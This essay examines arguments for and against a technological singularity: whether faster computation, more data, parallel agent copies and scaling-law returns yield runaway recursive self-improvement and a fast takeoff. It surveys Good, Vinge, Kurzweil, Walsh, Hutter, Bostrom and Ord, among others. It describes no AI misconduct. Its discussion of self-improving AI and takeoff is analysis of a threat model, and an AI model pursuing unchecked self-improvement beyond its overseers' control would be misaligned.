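# Arguments against the technological singularity: do more data and faster computation yield ever greater intelligence?

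## What does the singularity argument claim, and where do data and speed enter it?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) traces the word to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant progress in general, but most later writers mean an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) does the research to design a better one, and does so faster than the last. This mechanism is called recursive self-improvement.

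Many arguments for the singularity rely on the facts that computers keep getting faster and can take in far more data than any person. The critics accept both facts but deny that ever greater intelligence follows.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

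Good discusses speed and data when he considers how to build the first machine, not in that chain of reasoning, and he is cautious about both. He expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but thought it fairly probable that the machine would also need an enormous number of parts working in parallel, as the brain has. He estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime and that a computer of the 1960s could already store as many. The hard part was recalling the right statement when it was needed. Good also thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. This claim is important, but he offered no derivation for the factor of two, and anyone who thinks that each gain in intelligence takes more resources than the last will dispute it.

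Hardware became central to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and based the forecast "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He argued that humans outpace natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and that machines will run such simulations much faster. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he argued, it will create yet more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge had doubts about speed, however. He distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs fast from a stronger kind of superhuman mind, and thought the difference profound. He also wrote that if the singularity failed to happen, hardware performance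 would level off because nobody could automate the design work behind it, and the runaway would never start.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from the trend in computing speed. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the rate of growth was increasing. Kurzweil explained this by feedback. Each generation of tools helps to make the next, success attracts more money, and when one method runs out, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, another takes over. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a forecast that by 2045 people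 will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines.

Kurzweil's plot measures calculations per dollar, and he assumes that intelligence will grow with them. This assumption is easy to miss in his example of a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. He bases the increase in speed on the trend but assumes the increase in intelligence.

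### Training a model and running it

In current AI, hardware affects ability through machine learning. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples (the training data), measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce that error. Running the model means using it on new problems after training. Compute is the amount of calculation used for training or running a model, and test-time compute is the part a trained model uses while working on a problem.

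A faster chip makes a finished model answer sooner but does not make it more capable. It also gives developers more compute for the same time or money, which they can use to build a larger model, train on more data, let the model work longer on each problem or run more copies at once. Speed and data are therefore hard to separate in practice because, as Walsh observes, bigger data sets and bigger networks both need more processing power.

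One word causes trouble here. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", while statisticians mean by inference the drawing of a conclusion from evidence. The dispute about data concerns the statisticians' sense, which was also Good's. He held that a rational person weighs two things: how probable a hypothesis H was beforehand, and how probable the evidence E would be if H were true. Bayes' theorem combines them:

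P(H given E) is proportional to P(H) × P(E given H).

New data changes the conclusion only through the last term, so a reasoner who cannot work out what to expect under each hypothesis gains little from another million observations.

### Four premises

To get from faster computers and more data to an intelligence explosion, a proponent needs four premises:

1. Faster computation gives more intelligence.
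2. More data gives more intelligence.
3. More intelligence gives better AI design.
4. Returns do not shrink fast enough to stop the loop.

The premise about speed usually enters the argument as it does in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a late-1990s essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He estimated the brain's computing capacity, then extrapolated processor speed by Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to predict when computers would have enough raw power to match a human intellect. The economist Anton Korinek wrote the idea as "INTELLIGENCE = F(COMPUTE)" in his 2026 slides. He tied it to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. By his figures, the compute behind frontier models grows more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms make each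 unit of compute 2.5 times as effective. The next step in his slides is a model that can train better successors.

How fast intelligence grows then depends on the shape of F. Korinek's two rates together multiply effective compute roughly tenfold each year. If intelligence is proportional to compute, it also grows tenfold each year. If it rises with the logarithm of compute, it gains only the same fixed amount each year, even though each year's increase in compute is ten times the last.

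The critics attack at different points:

| Premise | What its critics reply |
|---|---|
| Faster computation gives more intelligence | Speed is not depth: a faster machine reaches the same conclusions, only sooner |
| More data gives more intelligence | Flawed data can make a conclusion worse; interpreting data is the scarce skill; some questions need observations that nobody has yet made |
| More intelligence gives better AI design | Skill at a task differs from the ability to improve one's own intelligence, as Walsh argues |
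| Returns do not shrink fast enough to stop the loop | Each gain costs more than the last, so the loop slows or levels off |

The need for new observations also affects the premise about speed, because a slow experiment takes just as long to finish even if a machine thinks a thousand times faster.

Not every proponent holds all four premises. The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" and that progress would take new insight, which Moore's law does not supply. Good's original argument, that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence, needs only the premises about design and returns. A critic who shows that speed and data do not add up to intelligence has removed the basis for Vinge's and Kurzweil's timetables, and with it much of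 the reason to expect an explosion soon, but would still have to refute a premise about design or returns to defeat Good's argument.

### Intelligence has no agreed unit

All four premises compare amounts of intelligence, which has no agreed unit. One of Walsh's two "mathematical quibbles", which matter more than the name suggests, is that exponential growth has no true singularity. The function 1/(1 − t) has one, because its value and slope grow without limit as t approaches 1, whereas the exponential function 2^t has a finite value and slope at every t. Most proponents claim only exponential growth, and Kurzweil grants that his growth rates stay finite and only look infinite to people living through them.

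Walsh also quibbles with the scale used to measure intelligence. Scores of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 grow exponentially, but their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which form a straight line, even though the machines are the same. Even a curve with a true singularity becomes a straight line on a suitable scale. For example, if x = 1/(1 − t), then 1 − 1/x = t. Calling the growth of intelligence exponential therefore means little until someone names the quantity and gives a reason for measuring it that way.

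Capability indices are one of the two kinds of measure that dominate current debate. Each combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. The gap between two models can depend on how an index combines the benchmarks. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*, in November 2026, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but trailed it by three points on the index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

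The nonprofit METR publishes a task time horizon for AI agents, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an agent has at least an even chance of completing. Shivam's article *AI singularity explained*, in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, gives METR's figures as about four minutes for a model of March 2024 and roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings, one every three months on average. One could call this growth an explosion or a fast but regular pace. The figures don't show whether a twelve-hour task takes twice the intelligence of a six-hour task.

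If each machine designs a clearly better one in less time than its predecessor took, the process is accelerating whatever unit we use for intelligence, because changing the unit alters neither the order of the machines nor their dates. Vinge's phrase about a still shorter time scale describes this kind of acceleration. But this test depends on what counts as a generation. Shivam reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73, and about 60 on average during 2026. He rightly warns that version numbers are partly a marketing decision and that quicker releases may each contain less progress.

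### Superhuman AI without a runaway

A person can reject the singularity and still expect machines to surpass people, as Walsh does. In 2016 he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially; he thought we might have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves". The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, whom Vinge cites as the respected opponents of his day, reject an earlier step in the argument, that machines can have minds.

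Different evidence counts against each of the two denials. A machine that beats every mathematician at mathematics would be strong evidence against the view that superhuman performance is impossible, but it would not count against Walsh, who denies a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades.

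### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several prominent people in the industry said that the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless* in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same on 22 July. Two months earlier Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made the weaker claim that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam, who collected these statements, notes that Altman was more careful in a June 2025 essay, which described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026.

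Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest version on 17 October, in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. Clark (2026) introduced the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, and called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". His evidence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), was that AI is rapidly getting better at hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. He described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and those improvements allow more capable AI. People are still part of that loop, whereas in Good's loop the machine does the designing.

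The July claims had already drawn replies. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the claimants had defined the term. He checked the usual definitions, including Good's, and found that none had been met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own remark, since Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom was more sympathetic. According to Shivam, he saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in systems that still cannot learn continually. He also thought that people inside a singularity might not be able to tell when they had entered it.

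Good's sense is the one that matters for the four premises, and in that sense Marcus and Russell have the better case. Clark's evidence shows acceleration, which alone cannot settle whether returns will shrink. A process that will later level off also speeds up at first, and its early curve can look just like the start of a runaway process.

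## Does a faster computer make a more intelligent machine?

Walsh disputes the first of the four premises, that faster computation gives more intelligence. Proponents point out that silicon is far faster than brain tissue and keeps getting faster. Walsh replies, adapting a thought of Vinge's, that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. If its brain ran a thousand times faster, it would have the same thoughts in a thousandth of the time, but it would still lack whatever a dog's brain lacks for chess.

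Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Most of Pinker's passage is about imagined futures that never arrived, such as domed cities and jet-pack commuting. His remark about processing power is true, but few proponents of the singularity would deny it, since a computer without a suitable program does nothing useful at any speed. Walsh's better reason for doubt is that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, and it is far from clear that a higher clock speed can replace them.

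The example of a fast-thinking dog works well against Kurzweil, who extrapolated calculations per dollar and assumed that intelligence would keep pace. It works less well against Good, whose machine already designs machines better than people do, because a dog's limits are poor evidence of how much a fast-thinking engineer could achieve.

### A speed explosion from inside and outside

One well-known argument for the singularity relies only on machines getting faster, not more intelligent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it roughly like this in 1996. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines as able as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the one after that three months. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings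 would fit into four years.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity, but he asks what would explode. He defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources, and an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky's sum establishes only a speed explosion, because it doesn't require the last machine to have any idea that the first could not have had.

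Hutter then imagines a virtual world of software minds (the insiders), with ordinary people (the outsiders) watching it. If extra compute speeds up everything in the virtual world equally, neither group sees intelligence increase. The insiders notice no change, because their thoughts and their surroundings accelerate together. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down, and people there seem slower but no less clever. The outsiders see life in the virtual world speed up until they can't follow it. For a while they can record it and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their equipment can't keep up and they may see only noise.

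The result changes if only the minds speed up. Each mind can then think longer about every observation, which should improve its decisions, but new information arrives more slowly relative to its thinking. If only the surroundings speed up, each mind has more information for each decision but less time to think. Hutter expects both kinds of gain to run out at some point. He finds the boundary between speed and intelligence hard to draw, and doesn't conclude that the two are unrelated. If two programs give the same answer to every question, anyone working to a deadline would probably call the quicker one more intelligent.

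He also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, a machine that played perfectly could not improve, however fast it ran. A machine could also play chess perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but no feasible computer could do this.

### What a thousand times the compute buys

Chess shows why raw speed goes such a short way in an exhaustive search. Suppose each player has 30 possible moves at every turn, counting one player's move as a turn. Looking two turns ahead means examining 30 × 30 = 900 positions. Four turns means 810,000, and six means 729 million. This growth is known as combinatorial explosion. The number of extra turns that a thousandfold increase in compute buys is

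log 1,000 / log 30 ≈ 2.03.

The next thousandfold increase buys only two more. At a billion positions a second, looking 20 turns ahead would take about eleven trillion years.

Better methods improve this a great deal. The standard one, alpha-beta pruning, skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Say the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It tries a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move at once, without looking at the other 29 replies. If the program always happens to examine the best move first, the savings are enormous:

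| Turns ahead | Positions, exhaustive search | Positions, pruning at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729 million | 53,999 |
| 8 | 656 billion | about 1.6 million |

Each extra turn now multiplies the work by about 5.5, the square root of 30, so a thousandfold increase in compute lets a program search four turns further instead of two. Real programs get only part of this benefit because they have to guess which move is best. The saving also grows with depth, from about 450-fold at four turns to about 400,000-fold at eight, so no fixed increase in speed can make up for the worse method.

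Learned evaluation also helps a program that can't search to the end of the game. Such a program has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning, and a model trained on many games can make that estimate much more accurate. The model can also suggest which moves deserve attention. If it narrows 30 candidate moves to 5 at each turn, a thousandfold increase in compute lets the program search more than four turns further ahead, even without pruning.

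In the early 1980s Ken Thompson tested how search depth affected playing strength by having his chess machine Belle play versions of itself that searched to different depths. Each extra turn of depth added roughly 200 points on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected score. Searching one turn deeper took about 5.5 times as much computation, so each doubling of computation added about 80 points, and a machine twice as fast would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the slower one. Later tests mostly found smaller gains at greater depths. In 2017 DeepMind reported that its Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the same trained network chose its moves without searching.

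Even at 80 rating points per doubling of computation, the returns are only logarithmic. But ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would add 800 points, and a player with an 800-point lead scores about 99 per cent. A machine that sees only a few turns further can therefore win nearly every game. A critic who shows that returns are logarithmic has not yet shown that they are unimportant.

Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *From AGI to ASI* that giving more compute to a brute-force search fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. The breakthroughs came from more efficient search, but compute produced some of that efficiency. DeepMind's AlphaZero played against itself, searched for good moves and trained on the results, so that each new search began with better judgement. People designed this method, and compute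 then brought the program to superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. Faster computation can therefore make a program more intelligent if the program has a method for turning extra computation into better judgement, which Walsh's dog lacks.

Current language models can make a similar conversion. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering, and this made it far more capable than its predecessors. That counts against Walsh's remark that intelligence is "much more than thinking faster or longer", at least for problems where longer thought helps. The technologist Ramez Naam finds that here too, many test scores rise roughly logarithmically with thinking time.

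Faster computers don't make every problem solvable. Walsh points out that exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with algorithms whose running time grows even faster, and that no amount of power makes an undecidable problem decidable. (A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly.) He grants that rules of thumb often work well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a superintelligence need not solve undecidable problems, since many hard problems are solvable. He is right about that. These limits rule out an all-knowing machine but not one that is far better than people.

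### How far could speed alone go?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers speeding up a human mind rather than a dog's. He defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

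This argument holds even if Walsh is right that speed adds no new kind of thought. Few people would deny that a machine had superhuman ability if it did a century's worth of good mathematics in a morning. But Bostrom's figures apply only to work done entirely by thinking, not to experiments.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) accepted in *The Singularity* that speed and intelligence could each explode without the other, but thought that the two explosions worked particularly well together. He imagined a series of machines, each of which spends two years of its own time building a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. As in Yudkowsky's sum, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, so intelligence would also grow without limit. After ten generations, just short of the four-year mark, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast but only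 2.6 times as intelligent. The schedule is short because each machine is faster than the last, but the growth in intelligence depends on the assumption that every 10 per cent gain takes the same two years of thought. That assumption belongs to the fourth premise, about returns.

Yampolskiy responds to Walsh's fast-thinking dog argument by noting that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. This is true, but the extra marks come from questions that the slower mind could have answered with more time. Extra speed would not help with a question that neither mind could ever answer.

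Yampolskiy also thinks a dog might play a decent game of chess after thousands of years of training, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. Nobody has taught a dog chess, but trainers have taught animals to use signs and do simple arithmetic. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by saying that some people missing most of their brain have had nearly normal abilities. He compares the dog to the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster. He says Walsh's argument is speculation until somebody runs the experiment on a simulated dog.

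A 286 is a general-purpose computer that can run any program that fits in its memory, so speed may well be all it lacks. Yampolskiy's comparison assumes that a dog's brain is general in the same way, which is the point in dispute. Thousands of years of training would also change what the dog knows, which speed alone does not. If the dog thinks a thousand times faster but its trainer does not, the wait between lessons is a thousand times longer for the dog, which is Hutter's case of the mind short of information. Yampolskiy had earlier written that faster hardware improves a system's performance but not its ability to improve itself, which takes new algorithms, and Walsh agrees with him on that point.

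### Do minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can create and understand any explanation that any mind could. He starts from a similar property of computers, the universality of computation: any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If people are universal in this way, minds with the same ability can differ only in speed, memory and what they know. Deutsch therefore rejects the idea that some minds could be beyond human understanding, as human minds are beyond that of dogs.

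Yampolskiy mentions a related idea, the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate exactly the same functions as a universal computer. He offers it as a reason some experts treat human-level intelligence as special, whereas Walsh sees it as just one point on a spectrum running from cockroaches to people and beyond. But the thesis concerns what people can calculate by following a procedure, so it does not establish the further claim Deutsch needs, that people can find every procedure and explanation worth having.

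Parts of Deutsch's view count against the singularity. If he is right, machines will never have thoughts that people couldn't in principle understand, so "beyond prediction" would mean only that events moved too fast to predict. People could also use computers to add to their own speed and memory. And faster chips don't supply a program that creates explanations. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that nobody yet knew how to write one, and that finding out would take a philosophical advance.

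For a machine that already has this ability, however, Deutsch's view removes the objection that more speed does not bring more depth. In his view there is no greater depth to reach, so a machine a million times faster than a person would have most of the advantage that any mind could have. Deutsch therefore agrees with Walsh about the dog but supports Bostrom's argument about the fast scientist. On balance, his view helps the argument for a rapid takeoff, provided that AI first becomes universal in his sense.

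It helps less than it seems to, because "given enough time and memory" can hide very large differences. Both programs in the chess table choose equally good moves, yet at eight turns one does about 400,000 times as much work as the other. One could call that gap a difference in speed or in knowledge of a better method. A chip ten times faster won't close it. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale of intelligence. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, without simply being faster, and he thinks the series could continue.

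### Many copies at once

A developer can also use extra compute to run more copies of a model at the same speed, and many forecasts rely on this. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that companies would soon be able to run many millions of human-level AI systems. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence, even if each stayed at the human level.

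Copies are a weaker form of speed, though. One machine running a thousand times faster can do the work of a thousand copies by attending to each in turn, if it has enough memory. A thousand copies can't always match the fast machine, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, the job speeds up by a factor of

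1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If a tenth of a job must be done sequentially, 100 workers can finish it about nine times as fast as one worker, and a billion workers no more than ten times as fast.

Research is also hard to speed up by adding researchers, because they can duplicate each other's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that a second factory doubles output, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Researchers therefore need ways to divide the work and to share and combine results, and only so many can work usefully at any given time. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share everything they record. But identical systems also tend to make the same mistakes,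 and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Naam collected the experimental evidence in October 2026. He grants that extra agents finish many kinds of work sooner, and asks whether they also solve harder problems. He ranks the results by how fast output grows with input. If output grows as the input raised to a power a, doubling the output takes 2^(1/a) times the input, which is 4 times if a is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse. If each tenfold increase in agents adds five points, going from one agent to a billion adds only 45 points. Sub-logarithmic returns are worse still, because each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

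Naam reads the clearest evidence as showing that larger teams bring logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains on hard problems, and that some results may stop improving altogether. Models of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. In a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers they write. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

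Naam admits that there is less data than he would like. His charts compare the models with experiments at a scale of 100 agents and then extend the curves to a billion agents, ten million times as many. The trend could easily change in either direction over that range. The measurements also describe today's agents and today's ways of organising them, and developers are trying to improve both.

Smaller experiments show that whether adding AI agents helps depends heavily on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 trials in which the researchers kept the prompts, tools and compute budget fixed. Teams did up to 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into independent parts. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step changes what the next can use, every team did 39 to 70 per cent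 worse. Once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time, adding more agents usually helped little or made the results worse.

A Stanford group compared single agents with teams given the same total compute. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that one agent nearly always matched or beat a team on reasoning problems, because each handover risked losing information. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text, since dividing it up helped filter out the noise. In a third experiment, agents that each saw part of a national flag had to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the work, gives 16 as the best group size; larger groups split into rival camps. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that teams of different models did better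 than uniform ones, which supports Trammell's point about the Einsteins.

The main counter-evidence comes from much larger groups. OpenAI credits its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* suggests that such groups may be a new way of turning compute into ability. In it, OpenAI's Noam Brown says the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to exchange messages and encouraging them to pursue shared goals. The Stanford tests used models from 2025, so their results may not hold for agents trained this way. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the persistence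 that worked in mathematics to work in AI research too.

Naam replies that 10,000 is the number of agents that ran, which doesn't show how much the last 9,000 contributed. This is a fair objection, because a single success has no comparison group. Newer models have trouble coordinating too. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes an informal test with 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in which four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

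The evidence so far supports Naam on the direction of the effect but doesn't justify extrapolating the curve to a billion agents. To get better evidence, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the point at which extra agents stop helping can move, and how quickly.

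## How much does each increase in data and computation buy?

Researchers have measured the returns to compute much more closely in training than in teams of agents. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, L. Scaling laws predict L from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on.

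### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. A and B set how large the terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations.

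In an influential 2020 study, OpenAI researchers advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

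The advice was sound, but the constants published with it were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to 240 of the original results, which they recovered from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponents for print had made the errors worse. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla.

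These constants determine how much more data and computation it takes to reduce the loss. Halving A/N^a takes 2^(1/a) times as many parameters, which is 7.7 times for a = 0.34. Halving B/D^b takes 2^(1/b) times as much text, which is 11.9 times for b = 0.28. Compute grows with the product of parameters and text, so halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much compute. The table repeats the calculation for the unrounded constants, for the re-fit, and for a fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that used a different body of web text and assumed equal exponents.

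| Fit | a | b | Parameters | Text | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 7.7× | 11.9× | 91× |
| The same, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 7.7× | 11.4× | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.3× | 6.7× | 49× |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1× | 7.1× | 51× |

A second halving costs the same factor again, so on the re-fit two halvings take about 2,400 times the compute.

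The Chinchilla advice to increase model size and data together has held up well, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits the original data well, but predicts loss less accurately the further it is extended beyond the models used to fit it. On one large set of training runs, a newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) made less than half the error when extended to larger models or more data, though hardly any less at the farthest points. Many developers now deliberately train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They accept a higher loss for the same training compute because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

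### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns to increasing computation are very poor. Researchers usually draw scaling laws on logarithmic axes, which make a steep rise in compute look like steady progress in accuracy. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord redraws the 2020 law on ordinary axes. In that law, loss falls as the 0.05th power of compute, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs rise as the 20th power of the result. Ord adds that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He thinks that in any other field we would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take a constant need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing.

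Ord's factor of a million isn't comparable with the factors in the table, because it is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss under a law with no floor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described it as the increase needed to halve the error "that's remaining", which a listener could easily take to mean the reducible loss. On the re-fit, Chinchilla's total loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, E, so no amount of compute could halve it. Ord also notes that the 2022 curve bends away from a straight line and concludes that returns are even worse than the 2020 law suggested. But a floor would bend the curve by itself, even if the reducible part kept falling at the same rate.

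Even with this correction, the returns look small. At a loss of 1.97, a model assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of 13.9 per cent. Using 49 times the compute raises that to 15.0 per cent, and the maximum is 16.2 per cent.

But small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability. With the re-fitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is only 1.3 per cent lower than Gopher's (2.4 per cent with the original constants), yet it gained those seven points on MMLU. Much of any text is easy to predict, so the average loss may fall only slightly when a model improves on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right. With either set of constants, a seventyfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss. Ord himself calls the leap from each of these GPT models to the next very perceptible, although GPT-4 also benefited from changes other than scale.

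Long tasks magnify small gains further. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of jobs. At 99.5 per cent it finishes 61 per cent. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a similar model proposed by Ord, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. If so, halving the failure rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete at any given success rate. A modest improvement in reliability could then appear as a doubling of METR's time horizon.

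Ord's objection is to the cost of lowering the loss. He grants that the effects in the world may scale much better than the loss does, and that a company may profit from paying 70 times as much for a better model. But if training compute grows fourfold a year, the reducible loss halves about every three years, and this steady progress lasts only as long as spending keeps multiplying. He thinks better algorithms don't remove this limit, because they lower the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor and don't change the exponent. This makes the fourth premise harder to defend, since a self-improving AI would have to keep finding more compute or savings of the same size. It doesn't refute the premise, because the loss formula doesn't show how much ability each halving adds.

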